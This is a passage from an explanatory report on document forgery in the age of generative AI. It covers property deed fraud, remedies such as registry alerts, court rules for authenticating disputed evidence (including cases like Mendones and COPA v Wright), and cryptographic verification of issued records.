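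Tennessee's figures cover only buildings, so they miss the vacant land that impostors prefer, and the FBI's include rental and timeshare scams. Both sets of figures end before the latest AI tools were released. In England, by contrast, the figures rose. HM Land Registry prevented fraud against property worth an average of about £39 million a year between 2020 and 2025 (£194 million in total), and HM Land Registry (2026) reports more than £63 million for 2025–26. Rising house prices and better detection could explain part of that increase.

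The evidence is consistent with a real rise in seller impersonation, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed compared with online land records, remote closings and stolen personal data. A county could begin to find out by asking police to record how each forger made the documents, when a seized computer or a confession reveals it.

### Alerts and restrictions

Alerts to owners are the most popular remedy, and 83% of NAR's respondents rated them effective. Their value depends on when they arrive. HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service emails the account holder when somebody applies to change an entry, before the change takes effect. In one case, an alert led the owners of a £360,000 bungalow to visit it. They found somebody had changed the locks and put up a "For Sale" sign, and the registry cancelled the transfer.

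American alerts usually arrive after the county has recorded the deed. They let an owner act before the buyer starts building, but the owner still has to clear the title. The owners who most need alerts are also the least likely to sign up for them. The Property Alert service had just over 900,000 accounts in March 2026, while the register has more than 26 million titles. California has given every county except Los Angeles, which has its own programme, until January 2027 to start mailing a notice to the supposed seller within 30 days of recording a deed. Owners won't have to sign up for these notices, but a notice sent to an abandoned address still won't reach them.

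In England, an owner can ask the registry to add a counter-fraud restriction to her title, which can protect her even if she doesn't read her email. The registry then won't register a sale unless a conveyancer certifies that the person who signed is the registered owner. This gives a named professional a reason to check identity more carefully, though a good enough forgery could deceive the conveyancer too.

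Several American states are considering a "freeze" that the owner lifts before selling. A fraudster with Hale's personal details could lift it first, or her heirs might be unable to lift it after she dies. The Uniform Law Commission's study committee noted both risks when it proposed the idea.

### Power to refuse or delay

Where the law requires recording staff to file deeds they suspect are forged, giving them more power could help. In Illinois, staff can refer a suspicious deed to an administrative law judge, and every county has had to provide this procedure since January 2026. Clerks don't have to decide ownership at the counter, and honest buyers get a hearing. However, a clerk must first notice something wrong, which is unlikely with a well-made deed from a respectable title company.

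Other states check the identity of the person bringing the deed. Since 2025, Texas has required photo identification from people who file in person. Lee County in Florida ran a two-year pilot that required identification for both seller and buyer, and it led to the arrest of a man who had used a fake driving licence. Most feedback from lawyers and the property industry was negative, but the county clerk recommended extending the scheme in a modified form.

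These checks work best against someone who forges a deed to himself and takes it to the county office. They do much less against seller impersonation, because the deed usually comes from a genuine closing agent whom the impostor has deceived. A "known filer" system, which would let registered lawyers and title companies file remotely while everyone else had to appear in person, has the same weakness. ALTA and AARP's *What is Deed Fraud?* proposes letting staff reject suspicious documents only when they come from unknown filers. Cole's deed would be exempt under that rule because it reaches the registry through a known filer.

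Requiring proof from the notary would address copied seals, the problem title companies report most often. Under one proposal, the notary would obtain a barcode online for each deed, and the county would check it before recording the deed. An impostor would then have to break into a notary's account instead of buying a stamp. In February 2026, the Uniform Law Commission authorised a committee to draft a law with this and other options, according to its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that commissioners debated the draft that year but did not vote on whether to approve it.

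HM Land Registry can hold an application while it investigates and can compare applications from the whole country. In one investigation, a report about several addresses led its staff to a group of linked people and companies and to 29 fraudulent applications, which they cancelled. The main offender received a ten-year sentence in April 2025. A county clerk who sees only one of those deeds has much less evidence of fraud.

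Some states have focused on undoing frauds more cheaply. Since October 2026, an Alabama state agency has been able to declare a fraudulent land sale void without a court case (Alabama Securities Commission, *The Alabama Property Protection Act*, 2026). In Texas, an owner can file a sworn statement that a deed is fraudulent and send notice to the people named in it. If nobody contradicts the owner within 120 days, a judge can rule from the documents alone.

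A quick procedure would save Hale thousands of dollars, but a seller who regrets a genuine sale could misuse it against an honest buyer. If Cole moved house and missed the notice, he could lose land he rightfully owned. Court clerks on Virginia's advisory group therefore opposed letting clerks correct ownership records without a judge's order.

### Identity standards and electronic conveyancing

Maine's commission concluded that preventing these frauds was more promising than undoing them. It voted 9–2 for a law requiring both estate agents and closing agents to verify every seller's identity. Maine Senate Democrats' *Sen. Henry Ingwersen expresses support for bill* (2026) calls a bill to impose this requirement the state's most urgent need, but the bill died two weeks later, on 19 March 2026 (BillSponsor's *Maine Senate Bill 2182* (2026)).

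Australia already requires lawyers, conveyancers and banks to take reasonable steps to verify a client's identity and confirm that the client has the right to deal with the land. Following a national standard normally counts as taking reasonable steps. The standard requires a face-to-face meeting, original documents such as a passport and driving licence, and a comparison of the photographs with the client's face. The professional keeps the evidence for at least seven years. HM Land Registry has published a comparable digital standard, which includes reading a passport's chip, but it is optional for English conveyancers.

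Under a compulsory standard, an impostor can't shop around for the least careful agent, and an honest professional knows when they have done enough. The standard can also encourage people to collect the listed documents without thinking further. Comparing fraud figures before and after the standard wouldn't isolate its effect, because Australia introduced electronic conveyancing during the same period.

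Electronic conveyancing replaces posted deeds with a shared online system, in which lawyers for both sides sign the transfer and the banks move the money. It prevents a stranger from filing a paper deed and records who did what. Fraudsters have responded by attacking users' accounts. In 2018 criminals broke into an Australian conveyancer's email, used it to gain access to PEXA, the main platform, and diverted about A$250,000 from a family's house sale. The sale was genuine, so verifying the seller's identity could not have prevented the theft.

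In August 2025, HM Land Registry began accepting deeds with qualified electronic signatures, which a provider issues after checking the signer's identity, often with facial recognition. These deeds don't need a witness. Replacing the witness with the provider's check is sensible if that check is strong, since the registry doesn't contact witnesses anyway. But it gives fraudsters more reason to target the provider, as the Spanish arrest over face-changing software suggests.

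### Blockchain registers

India registers deeds without guaranteeing ownership, so a buyer with a registered deed can still discover that the seller never owned the land. In *Samiullah v State of Bihar* in November 2025, India's Supreme Court suggested considering blockchain for land records. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, with its entries linked so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. The court asked the Law Commission of India to study whether the technology could help join registration to proof of ownership, but it did not order any state to adopt it.

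The dispute concerned a more modest safeguard, a Bihar rule requiring registration officers to refuse a sale unless the seller could show that official land records already listed the property in their name. Many American recording offices have no such check. The court struck the rule down, partly because Bihar's records were so incomplete that many genuine owners could not comply. A blockchain would have the same problem, because someone would have to decide what to enter for each plot before the ledger could protect that entry.

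The main objection to a blockchain is that it preserves false entries as well as true ones. If an impostor persuades the registry to record a sale to Cole, that entry becomes permanent. Permanence alone doesn't make a blockchain unworkable, since Maine can't remove a forged deed from its files either and corrects the record by adding a court's order. A blockchain could work the same way, but a court or registry would need the power to add corrections, and everyone would still have to trust that office.

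The alternative is to let only the holder of Hale's secret cryptographic key transfer the field. A thief who copied the key could then sell the field, and if Hale died without leaving the key to anyone, her family could not transfer it.

A blockchain can expose tampering with old land records by a corrupt official or hacker, a serious concern where people bribe registry staff. The country of Georgia has stored cryptographic fingerprints of its land titles on a blockchain since 2017, while its registry office still decides what goes into the register. A blockchain does little against seller impersonation, where registry staff honestly record a sale that the owner never made.

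### Who bears the loss

The English indemnity covers every registered owner without anyone buying a policy, and the state can try to recover its payments from whoever caused the loss. It doesn't cover a defrauded buyer if the fraud is discovered after payment but before registration.

*Dreamvar (UK) Ltd v Mishcon de Reya* (2018) shows what can happen to that buyer. In 2014 Dreamvar, a small property company, paid £1.1 million for a London house to a man posing as the owner. The fraud came to light before the registry changed the register. The real owner kept his house, and Dreamvar sued the lawyers on both sides.

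The Court of Appeal accepted that Dreamvar's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, had not been negligent. But the firm held the purchase money on trust and could release it only for a genuine sale, so paying it to an impostor was a breach of trust. A court can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably, but the majority refused to, chiefly because Mishcon was insured and Dreamvar faced ruin. The impostor's solicitors were also liable, so the two firms could dispute how to divide the loss.

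Making the seller's solicitors pay encourages better checks, because they can ask to meet the impostor. This reason is weaker for making the buyer's solicitors pay, since they normally never see the seller and can do little more than ask the other firm what it checked. But the ruling also protects the innocent buyer and spreads the loss among clients generally through the cost of lawyers' insurance.

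Title insurance does a similar job in the United States, but only for people who buy it. In an example from Maine's commission, an owner pays $100,000 for vacant land in 2024, and an impostor sells it for $120,000 the following year. The owner and the buyer both have standard policies. The buyer's insurer would probably pay the full $120,000, because the forgery happened before that policy began, but it wouldn't cover the cost of anything the buyer had built. The owner would have to pay to clear the title, because a standard policy doesn't cover fraud that happens after the purchase.

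An enhanced policy would also cover the owner, but insurers in Maine commonly sell enhanced policies for homes and standard policies for vacant land. Lenders usually require a policy that protects their own interest, and a title search comes with it. A cash buyer of vacant land has no lender to require either, and impostors look for such buyers.

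## Admitting or contesting a document in court

Suppose the dispute over Margaret Hale's 1991 deed goes to trial. The buyer relies on the deed to keep his right of way, and the field's new owner calls it a forgery. The court must decide whether to admit the deed as evidence and, if so, whether to believe it. American federal courts admit a document on slight evidence that it is authentic and leave most doubts to the jury. English civil courts usually treat a document as authentic unless the other side objects by a deadline.

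### How a document gets into evidence in US federal courts

Under Rule 901(a), the buyer needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the deed is what he says it is. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The trial judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that Hale signed the deed. A witness who testifies that they saw her sign is normally enough.

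Suppose the judge hears the witness and thinks there is a 40% chance that the deed is genuine. If a reasonable juror could believe the witness, the judge should still find the deed authentic enough for the jury to see. The new owner can then challenge it with a handwriting examiner or the land records, and the jury decides whether it is genuine. If there is no jury, the judge makes both decisions and can admit the deed but give it little weight.

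On most other questions of admissibility, such as whether an expert is qualified, the judge must personally find that the necessary facts are more likely than not true. Authenticity has a lower standard because the rules treat it as a question of relevance. A deed is irrelevant to what Hale sold if she never signed it, and juries normally decide facts that determine relevance, such as whether she signed.

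Rule 902 lists "self-authenticating" records, which need no supporting witness. They include certified copies of public records, papers with a notary's certificate of acknowledgment, and business records that come with a signed certificate from the person who keeps them. Records of Native American tribes are not on the list, and Furman reports that in some recent prosecutions the government failed to prove a person's Indian status because it tried to authenticate tribal records another way and didn't meet the requirements. The committee has recommended adding the tribes to the list.

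Self-authentication is only as reliable as the office or notary that issues the certificate. For example, a certified copy of the false vehicle record that Judge Erica Yew imagined would still be self-authenticating.

The buyer can usually offer a scan, since Rule 1003 treats most duplicates like originals. The new owner needs a specific reason for doubt to insist on the original, such as the witness's address not existing in 1991. If the buyer says the original is lost, Rule 1004 lets him prove its contents in other ways unless he lost or destroyed it in bad faith. A jury then decides whether the original ever existed and whether the copy matches it. A lost deed is easier to prove from a copy than a lost will, because courts often presume that the testator revoked a lost will.

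### Raising a forgery in a federal civil case

A party who suspects a forgery has to act well before the trial:

1. Ask the other side for the original or the native file, and subpoena records from anyone who should have a matching copy, such as a bank or notary.
2. Answer any request to admit that a document is genuine. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party who doesn't reply within 30 days has normally admitted it.
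3. Object to the exhibit list. Unless the court sets other dates, the parties exchange lists at least 30 days before trial and have 14 days to object. A party who misses that deadline loses the right to contest authenticity unless the court finds good cause to excuse the delay.
4. Give the judge the evidence of forgery before the trial begins, so that the jury doesn't see the document while the lawyers argue about it.

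A litigant without a lawyer can easily miss the request to admit, because it arrives as an ordinary letter or email from the other side and the court doesn't send a reminder.

### The English notice to prove

Failing to object is even riskier in England. Under rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which Hopkins and Carvalho quote, a party who receives a document in disclosure (the exchange of relevant documents before trial) is "deemed to admit" its authenticity unless they serve a notice requiring the other side to prove it. The notice is due by the last date for serving witness statements or within seven days of disclosure, whichever is later. If statements are due on 1 June, the new owner has until then to challenge a deed the buyer disclosed in March, but until 6 June if the buyer disclosed it on 30 May. Australia's Federal Court allows 14 days after the party was permitted to inspect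 the document.

Rule 32.19 doesn't apply to the small claims track, which handles most English claims worth up to £10,000. A litigant there can dispute a receipt without serving a notice, but should still raise the dispute as early as possible.

The new owner can serve a notice to prove without any evidence of forgery. The buyer then has to produce credible evidence for the document, such as the witness or a handwriting report. But according to Hopkins and Carvalho, if the challenger doesn't produce enough evidence in reply, the court will accept the document unless the evidence for it is completely incredible. The new owner therefore still has to investigate.

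Accusing the buyer of forging the deed is a separate step. According to Norfolk Chamber's *Keeping it AI-uthentic in court*, a party must set out the allegation in its formal statement of case, early enough for the accused person to respond. In *Ndungu v SPG Ltd*, the claimant alleged that the defendant had forged minutes and an internal email, but had neither served a notice nor pleaded forgery, and didn't have enough evidence. The court rejected the challenge. A cautious litigant can serve the notice first and add the accusation only if the evidence supports it.

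A forger who is caught may lose the claim and have to pay the other side's costs. Signing a statement of truth that vouches for a false document is also contempt of court, punishable by up to two years in prison. Fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 is punishable by up to ten years.

The deadline is hardest to meet in a large case. Hopkins and Carvalho warn that a dishonest party could hide a forgery among hundreds of thousands of disclosed documents. If one lawyer reads 50 documents an hour for eight hours a day, reading 100,000 takes 250 working days. Hopkins and Carvalho still oppose abolishing the presumption, because proving every document would cost far too much and would favour rich parties even more. They suggest that parties might eventually have to certify whether AI created or edited any document they disclose, and be punished for contempt if the certificate is false. A determined forger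 would sign anyway, but the requirement would make lawyers ask their clients whether AI was used.

Some checks don't require an expert. Ashurst's *The wrong type of legal spectacles* describes claimants who used AI to compile emails for disclosure. The law firm's client was supposedly a party to many of them, so the firm compared them with the client's own copies and found wrong dates and added words. Norfolk Chamber similarly recommends being suspicious of a document that both sides should have but only one has.

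### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In March 2025 Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who were representing themselves, asked a court in Alameda County, California, to decide their case without a trial. Their exhibits included two videos of a witness, Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's face hardly moved and that the footage looped. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her order at length.

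The plaintiffs had also filed a video that appeared to show the real Haas, and Kolakowski compared the suspect videos with it. She found that the accent, rhythm, gestures and facial expressions were very different, and that the mouth movements in the suspect videos didn't match the words. In another exhibit, a man in colour stood against the black-and-white background of a security camera picture, and she concluded that somebody had added him. She also found that two screenshots of group chats were AI-generated or at least materially altered.

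When Maridol Mendones tried to shift the blame to Haas, Kolakowski examined the metadata of one video, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus running an old operating system. Apple's AI features need a much newer phone, so they could not have produced the video on that one. But anyone could have made the video with another program, and people can edit metadata. The comparison with the genuine video is much stronger evidence.

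On 11 July Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and explain why she shouldn't end their case. They contested her provisional ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September. She imposed a terminating sanction on them for intentionally submitting false evidence. DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025) reports that she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claim again. Kolakowski wrote that the sanction would show the public the court's "zero tolerance" for deepfakes, according to Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025). She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she considered both too severe and not remedial enough.

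The procedure was sound, and the defendants didn't need an expert. But it depended on the fakes being crude and on the plaintiffs having filed a genuine video to compare them with. CivAI and the National Center for State Courts used a popular consumer AI model to make a far more convincing version of one of the videos. Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits but wrote that she did "not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. The obvious fakes were enough for her to end the case anyway, but a judge couldn't do that if the only forgery were one convincing document.

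### Backdated files in COPA v Wright

A court with time and expert help can discover much more. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a group of cryptocurrency companies, asked the High Court in London to declare that he wasn't. Wright relied on drafts, notes and other files supposedly made before or around the time that Nakamoto introduced Bitcoin in 2008. In a judgment of May 2024, Mr Justice Mellor found that Wright was not Nakamoto and had forged documents on a large scale.

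Specialists in digital evidence compared the files with the history of the software that had supposedly produced them. Some of the backdated material referred to fonts that weren't released until 2012. Wright also presented an image of a hard drive (a single file containing a copy of everything on the drive), which he said dated from October 2007. The specialists found that someone had edited it in September 2023 on a computer with its clock set back. Wright's own experts agreed with many of the findings against him. Mellor later decided to refer the papers to prosecutors so they could consider charges of perjury and forgery.

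One of the exposed forgeries was on paper. Wright had produced handwritten notes of a meeting in August 2007, but the notepad manufacturer's records showed that it hadn't released that version of the pad until years later. This is the same kind of evidence as the laser-printed letterheads in the National Archives, and it doesn't depend on metadata.

Wright's mistakes were mainly anachronisms, so more fluent text from a chatbot wouldn't have hidden them. But exposing them took months of expert work, which COPA's members could afford.

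### If there were no digital trail

Hopkins and Carvalho imagine a shareholders' dispute in which one party, X, discloses board minutes from 1998. The minutes use the language of the period and name real people, some now dead. X says most of the company's records disappeared in an office move in 2003, and there is no backup server. The other shareholders suspect that X generated the minutes with AI but can't prove it.

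If they serve a notice to prove, X could testify to keeping the minutes in a box since 1998. The technical methods from *COPA* would add little, since nobody can compare the minutes with a file that no longer exists. In *Khatun v Hasan*, the judge found it telling that nobody could produce a text message or computer file about a will supposedly made in 2019, but a similar gap in records from 1998 is much less suspicious.

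The shareholders could still test the minutes. If X has a paper copy, an examiner can check whether the paper, toner and signatures fit the date. An important board decision should also show up in later accounts, auditors' letters and bank payments. Surviving directors may remember the meeting, and an old passport might show that someone listed as present was abroad. X could avoid some of these checks by inventing a decision that nobody acted on, but that would probably be less useful in the dispute.

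The shareholders can also ask the court to order an examination of X's present computers. If X used AI in 2026 to forge a document dated 1998, the computers may contain prompts in the browser history, cached files or records from AI programs, as Beckett (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and the Shifting Burden of Scrutiny for Litigators*. The search will find nothing if X used somebody else's phone. Beckett works for a firm that sells such examinations, but the advice is consistent with how the *COPA* forgeries came to light.

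### Documents more than 20 years old

American courts make old documents easier to authenticate because the people who could vouch for them have often died. Under Rule 901(b)(8), a document qualifies if it is at least 20 years old, its condition creates no suspicion about its authenticity, and it was in a place where an authentic document would probably be. Hale's deed would qualify if it came from the solicitors' strongroom and nothing on it looked wrong. Unlike the New South Wales presumption described earlier, the American rule only allows the deed to go before the jury.

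Courts normally exclude hearsay, which includes written statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert, but Rule 803(16) makes an exception for authenticated documents prepared before 1998. Until 2017 the exception covered authenticated documents at least 20 years old. The rulemakers switched to a fixed date because they expected a large number of old electronic files to qualify. A forger who wants a letter admitted as proof of its contents therefore has a reason to date it 1997 instead of 1999.

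These rules made sense when a forger needed old paper, a period typewriter and some knowledge of how people wrote at the time. AI can now produce a scan with yellowed paper, suitable type and convincing period wording in minutes. The document's condition creates no suspicion, and the forger chooses its apparent age. The remaining requirement, that someone found it in a likely place, is weak for a digital file, because anyone can copy one into a folder called "1997".

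A paper original is still much harder to forge than a scan. When a party offers only a scan, the judge should therefore apply the custody requirement to the paper original and ask who kept it, who scanned it and when, and where it is now. If nobody can answer, the claim that the document is 20 years old does not help to authenticate it. The present rule already allows this approach, because a scan with no known history is good reason for suspicion.

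### Proposed Rule 901(c)

The main American proposal would make it harder to admit a document after a serious challenge. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a law professor, first suggested it to the rules committee in 2024, as Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports. Under the committee's later version, which Furman sets out, a party who alleges that generative AI fabricated all or part of an exhibit would have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

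| | US federal courts now | Under draft Rule 901(c) | England, outside small claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the challenger must do | Object in time | Give notice and present evidence that could support a finding of AI fabrication | Serve a notice to prove in time |
| What the other side must then show | That a jury could find the document authentic | That it is more likely than not authentic | That it is more likely than not authentic |
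| Who decides | The jury, once the judge admits it | The judge, then the jury if the judge admits it | The judge |

In the example where the judge put the chance that Hale's deed was genuine at 40%, the jury would see the deed under the current rule but not under the draft. The draft's explanatory note says a witness's testimony would not ordinarily meet the higher standard by itself, because an honest witness may mistake a deepfake for the real thing. Meeting one of the examples listed in Rule 901(b) wouldn't be enough either. Those examples include the rule on old documents, so once the challenger had produced evidence of fabrication, a backdated letter could not be authenticated under that rule alone.

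According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed adding a list of possible grounds for a challenge to the note. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in custody, the absence of the native file, and the other side's known use of generative AI. The list sensibly focuses on a file's history, because people and detectors are poor at judging appearance. But genuine evidence often lacks metadata or a native file too, so a judge should give these facts more weight when the other side could easily have produced the file and won't explain why it hasn't.

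The draft is also narrower than it needs to be, because it covers only fabrication by generative AI. A challenger may have excellent evidence that a bank statement is false, such as a letter from the bank, but no evidence that the forger used AI. A rule about fabrication by any method would avoid this problem. The committee is already considering whether to cover all forms of AI, but that would still leave out forgeries made with ordinary editing software.

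The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records that the committee had worked on the problem at six successive meetings by May 2026. The committee has deliberately kept the draft in reserve, and UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that it wants a rule it can use quickly if problems arise. The committee heard from technical experts on 15 October 2026, and Brinsa describes the text at that stage as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

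### Proposed Rule 707 and its limits

Rule 707 would apply when a party openly offers an AI system's output in place of an expert's opinion. If the buyer's lawyer ran Hale's signature through a program and offered its conclusion that she wrote it, the lawyer would have to show that the program was reliable, as for a human expert. The rule wouldn't apply to a forged deed that the buyer presents as real, and it wouldn't have covered the videos in *Mendones*. People still often mention it as a response to deepfakes, and CivAI and the National Center for State Courts list it among the encouraging responses to fabricated evidence.

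Rule 707 could even make some forgeries harder to challenge. The version that Furman sets out would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, so a litigant who wanted to show a jury a detector's score for a suspicious payslip would probably need to hire one. That requirement is reasonable given detectors' error rates, but it removes what looks like the cheapest way to contest a document.

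The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later the committee revised it and decided to study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

### Louisiana, California, England and Canada

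Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 already requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an exhibit was false or artificially manipulated, and offered it without disclosing this, can face contempt proceedings and professional discipline. This gives lawyers a strong reason to ask a client for the native file. But the duty falls on lawyers, and the plaintiffs in *Mendones* represented themselves. CivAI and the National Center for State Courts write that AI-generated evidence is currently a problem mainly in such cases.

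A task force of California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, is preparing guidance on evaluating AI-generated evidence. The National Center for State Courts has published short reference cards with questions that a judge can ask about a suspect exhibit. Judges can use the cards now, even in a busy courtroom, but the cards don't change who has to prove what.

England has not changed its rules on disputed documents. According to Ashurst, guidance issued to judges in October 2025 warns that people are using AI to produce fake text, images and video. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has consulted on AI, but its proposals concern how lawyers and experts prepare statements and reports for court. Hopkins and Carvalho found no proposal to deal with forged letters, minutes or receipts.

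Canada's guidance is more detailed. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the Council released an updated document on AI and digital evidence in October 2026. The document is not binding. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), it advises judges to look at the rest of the evidence when someone claims an item is fake, and neither to accept the claim just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it out of hand.

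### How often federal judges see a challenge

The rules committee is waiting mainly because few judges have faced the problem. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges and received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Brinsa reports that fifteen judges, or 1.6%, said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of them had seen it only once.

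This result is a poor guide to forged documents. It covers only challenges to recordings and photographs, not to letters, bank statements or deeds. Because it counts challenges, it includes false accusations and omits forgeries that nobody noticed. Federal courts also hear few of the family, probate and small money disputes in which a homemade forgery is most likely to appear.

One survey reply described a case in which a federal grand jury in Texas indicted someone on the strength of false audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. The government later had the case dismissed without a public explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. Even so, the small number of recorded challenges is weak evidence that fabrication is rare,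 because a case like this one can be dismissed with no ruling on authenticity in its record.

### Have the existing rules worked?

Beckett argues that existing rules already give courts the legal framework they need, and that the difficulty is spotting suspicious documents. In *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, for example, a plaintiff relied on an image of a harassing text message supposedly displayed on her iPhone 5. Berman recalls that an expert showed the phone couldn't have displayed the emoji in the message. Courts dealt with Wright's backdated files and the *Mendones* videos under the same general rules.

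These successes don't show how often the rules fail, and in each of them either an expert was available or the fake was crude. Grimm wants a new rule because far more people can now produce convincing fakes, so more fakes will appear in cases where nobody can pay for an expert.

At the October meeting, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said she didn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in future. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) led with this warning. Brinsa rightly treats it as a prediction, and notes that Anderson's job includes work on provenance labels, the main alternative to detection. Even if she is right about images, courts could still use bank records, fonts and witnesses to expose many false documents.

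### Who can afford to contest a document

In an English small claim, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the winner can recover no more than £750 of an expert's fee. Suppose a tenant faces a £2,000 claim based on a forged inventory, and an expert would charge £1,500 and raise her chance of winning from 50% to 80%. On average, the expert's report would save her £600 (30% of £2,000) and she would recover £600 of the fee (80% of £750), leaving her £300 worse off than if she had not hired the expert. With the same fee and odds, an expert is worth hiring only if the claim is for more than £3,000.

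The forger has no such expense. The fee in this example is invented, and the example leaves out the harm to the tenant's reputation and the chance that the landlord gives up when he sees the report. But the problem is real, because examining a document doesn't get cheaper when the sum in dispute is smaller.

Draft Rule 901(c) wouldn't solve this problem, because the challenger would still have to produce evidence before the other side had to prove anything. If that evidence has to come from an expert, the rule would mainly help people who could already afford to contest a document. Judges can reduce the cost by letting a litigant rely on simpler evidence, such as a reply from the supposed issuer. Federal judges can also appoint an expert under Rule 706 and, in most civil cases, divide the fee between the parties as they think fit. English courts can order the two sides to share a single expert.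 These powers are more useful to a poor litigant than a new standard of proof, if judges are willing to use them in small cases.

### The liar's dividend

Making documents easier to challenge also helps dishonest people disown genuine ones. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage they get from everyone knowing that convincing fakes exist. CivAI and the National Center for State Courts report that defence lawyers have begun to use a "deepfake defence" against genuine recordings. Even a baseless allegation can succeed if the honest party can't afford to answer it.

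Suppose a woman has one screenshot of a threat from a former partner, who then destroyed her phone. Under the present American rule, she can testify that she received the message, and the court will normally admit the screenshot. Under draft Rule 901(c), the partner would first need to present evidence of fabrication, and according to the note, simply calling the screenshot a deepfake isn't enough. But if he swore that he never sent the message and showed that she uses an AI image generator, a judge might find that sufficient. Her own testimony would then not ordinarily be enough to get the screenshot admitted.

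The same rule could have protected the woman in Naples, Florida, who went to jail over a disputed text message. Because the two screenshots may look the same, no standard of proof helps the honest person in both situations, but promptly requesting records from the phone company or messaging service could.

Judges have so far been able to reject vague allegations. In the Canadian case *R v Medow*, the judge accepted that realistic deepfakes are widespread but declined to infer that anyone had altered the video of a confrontation with police (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI*, 2026). In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), Furman notes, an appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In another American case, *Lee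 v. City of Troy* (2021), the court set aside a judgment because a lawyer had told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

These rulings control what lawyers may argue, but they can't remove suspicions jurors already have. The best experimental evidence comes from politics. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how more than 15,000 American adults reacted when politicians falsely dismissed real scandals as misinformation. These denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. If jurors react the same way, a false denial may work better against a letter or a bank statement than against a recording. But jurors hear both sides at length and can compare the document with other evidence, so the effect may be quite different in size in court.

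Rebecca Delfino, a law professor in Los Angeles, has proposed that judges, rather than juries, should decide whether a disputed exhibit is authentic. This would keep a persuasive fake away from the jury and stop a lawyer from reviving an allegation of fakery that the judge had rejected. But if a judge wrongly admitted a forgery, the jury could not correct the mistake. *Mendones* suggests that judges can recognise a crude fake but may have no means of examining a better one. Draft Rule 901(c) is a safer compromise on this point, because the opponent could still attack the document in front of the jury after the judge had admitted it.

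## Issuing records that can be verified at source

A tenant who can't afford an expert could still expose a forged bank statement if the bank gave her a free way to check it in a minute. An issuer can run a look-up page, sign its files digitally or send its records straight to the office that needs them. With any of these methods, nobody has to judge a document by its appearance.

### One marksheet from issue to check

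Suppose a school board in India issues a marksheet to Asha Verma, who scored 71 in mathematics. Three years later she sends the file to an employer in Toronto who has never heard of the board.

After creating the file, the board first runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 gives a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a 71 in the file to a 91 gives a completely different one. To find another file with the same hash, a forger would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, which no computer could do.

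A hash doesn't show who made the file, so the board adds a digital signature. The board has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes. Its software calculates the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made from this hash with the matching private key. A forger can copy the signature into another file, but the check will fail because that file has a different hash.

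The board also sends the hash to a timestamp authority, a separate organisation that adds the current time and signs the result. The authority never sees the marksheet. Its timestamp proves that the file existed by that time, so nobody can backdate a new file. The file could still be older than its timestamp.

Finally, the board adds the hash to a public log. Anyone can copy the log, and no one can delete or change its entries without being noticed. The log guards against misuse of the board's key. A thief or a bribed employee could sign a false marksheet in secret, but if employers accept only marksheets in the log, the false one has to be logged too before they will accept it. The board can then spot an entry that doesn't match its files.

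The employer's software recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature, the timestamp and the log. It should also check whether the board has withdrawn the marksheet, perhaps after an inquiry into cheating. These checks take about a second. The employer still has to establish that the applicant is the Asha Verma named in the file, because a signed file can be copied as easily as any other file.

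### Why a million records need only 20 hashes

A log of one million records contains about 32 megabytes of hashes. Logs use a structure called a Merkle tree so that an employer can check one marksheet without downloading all the hashes.

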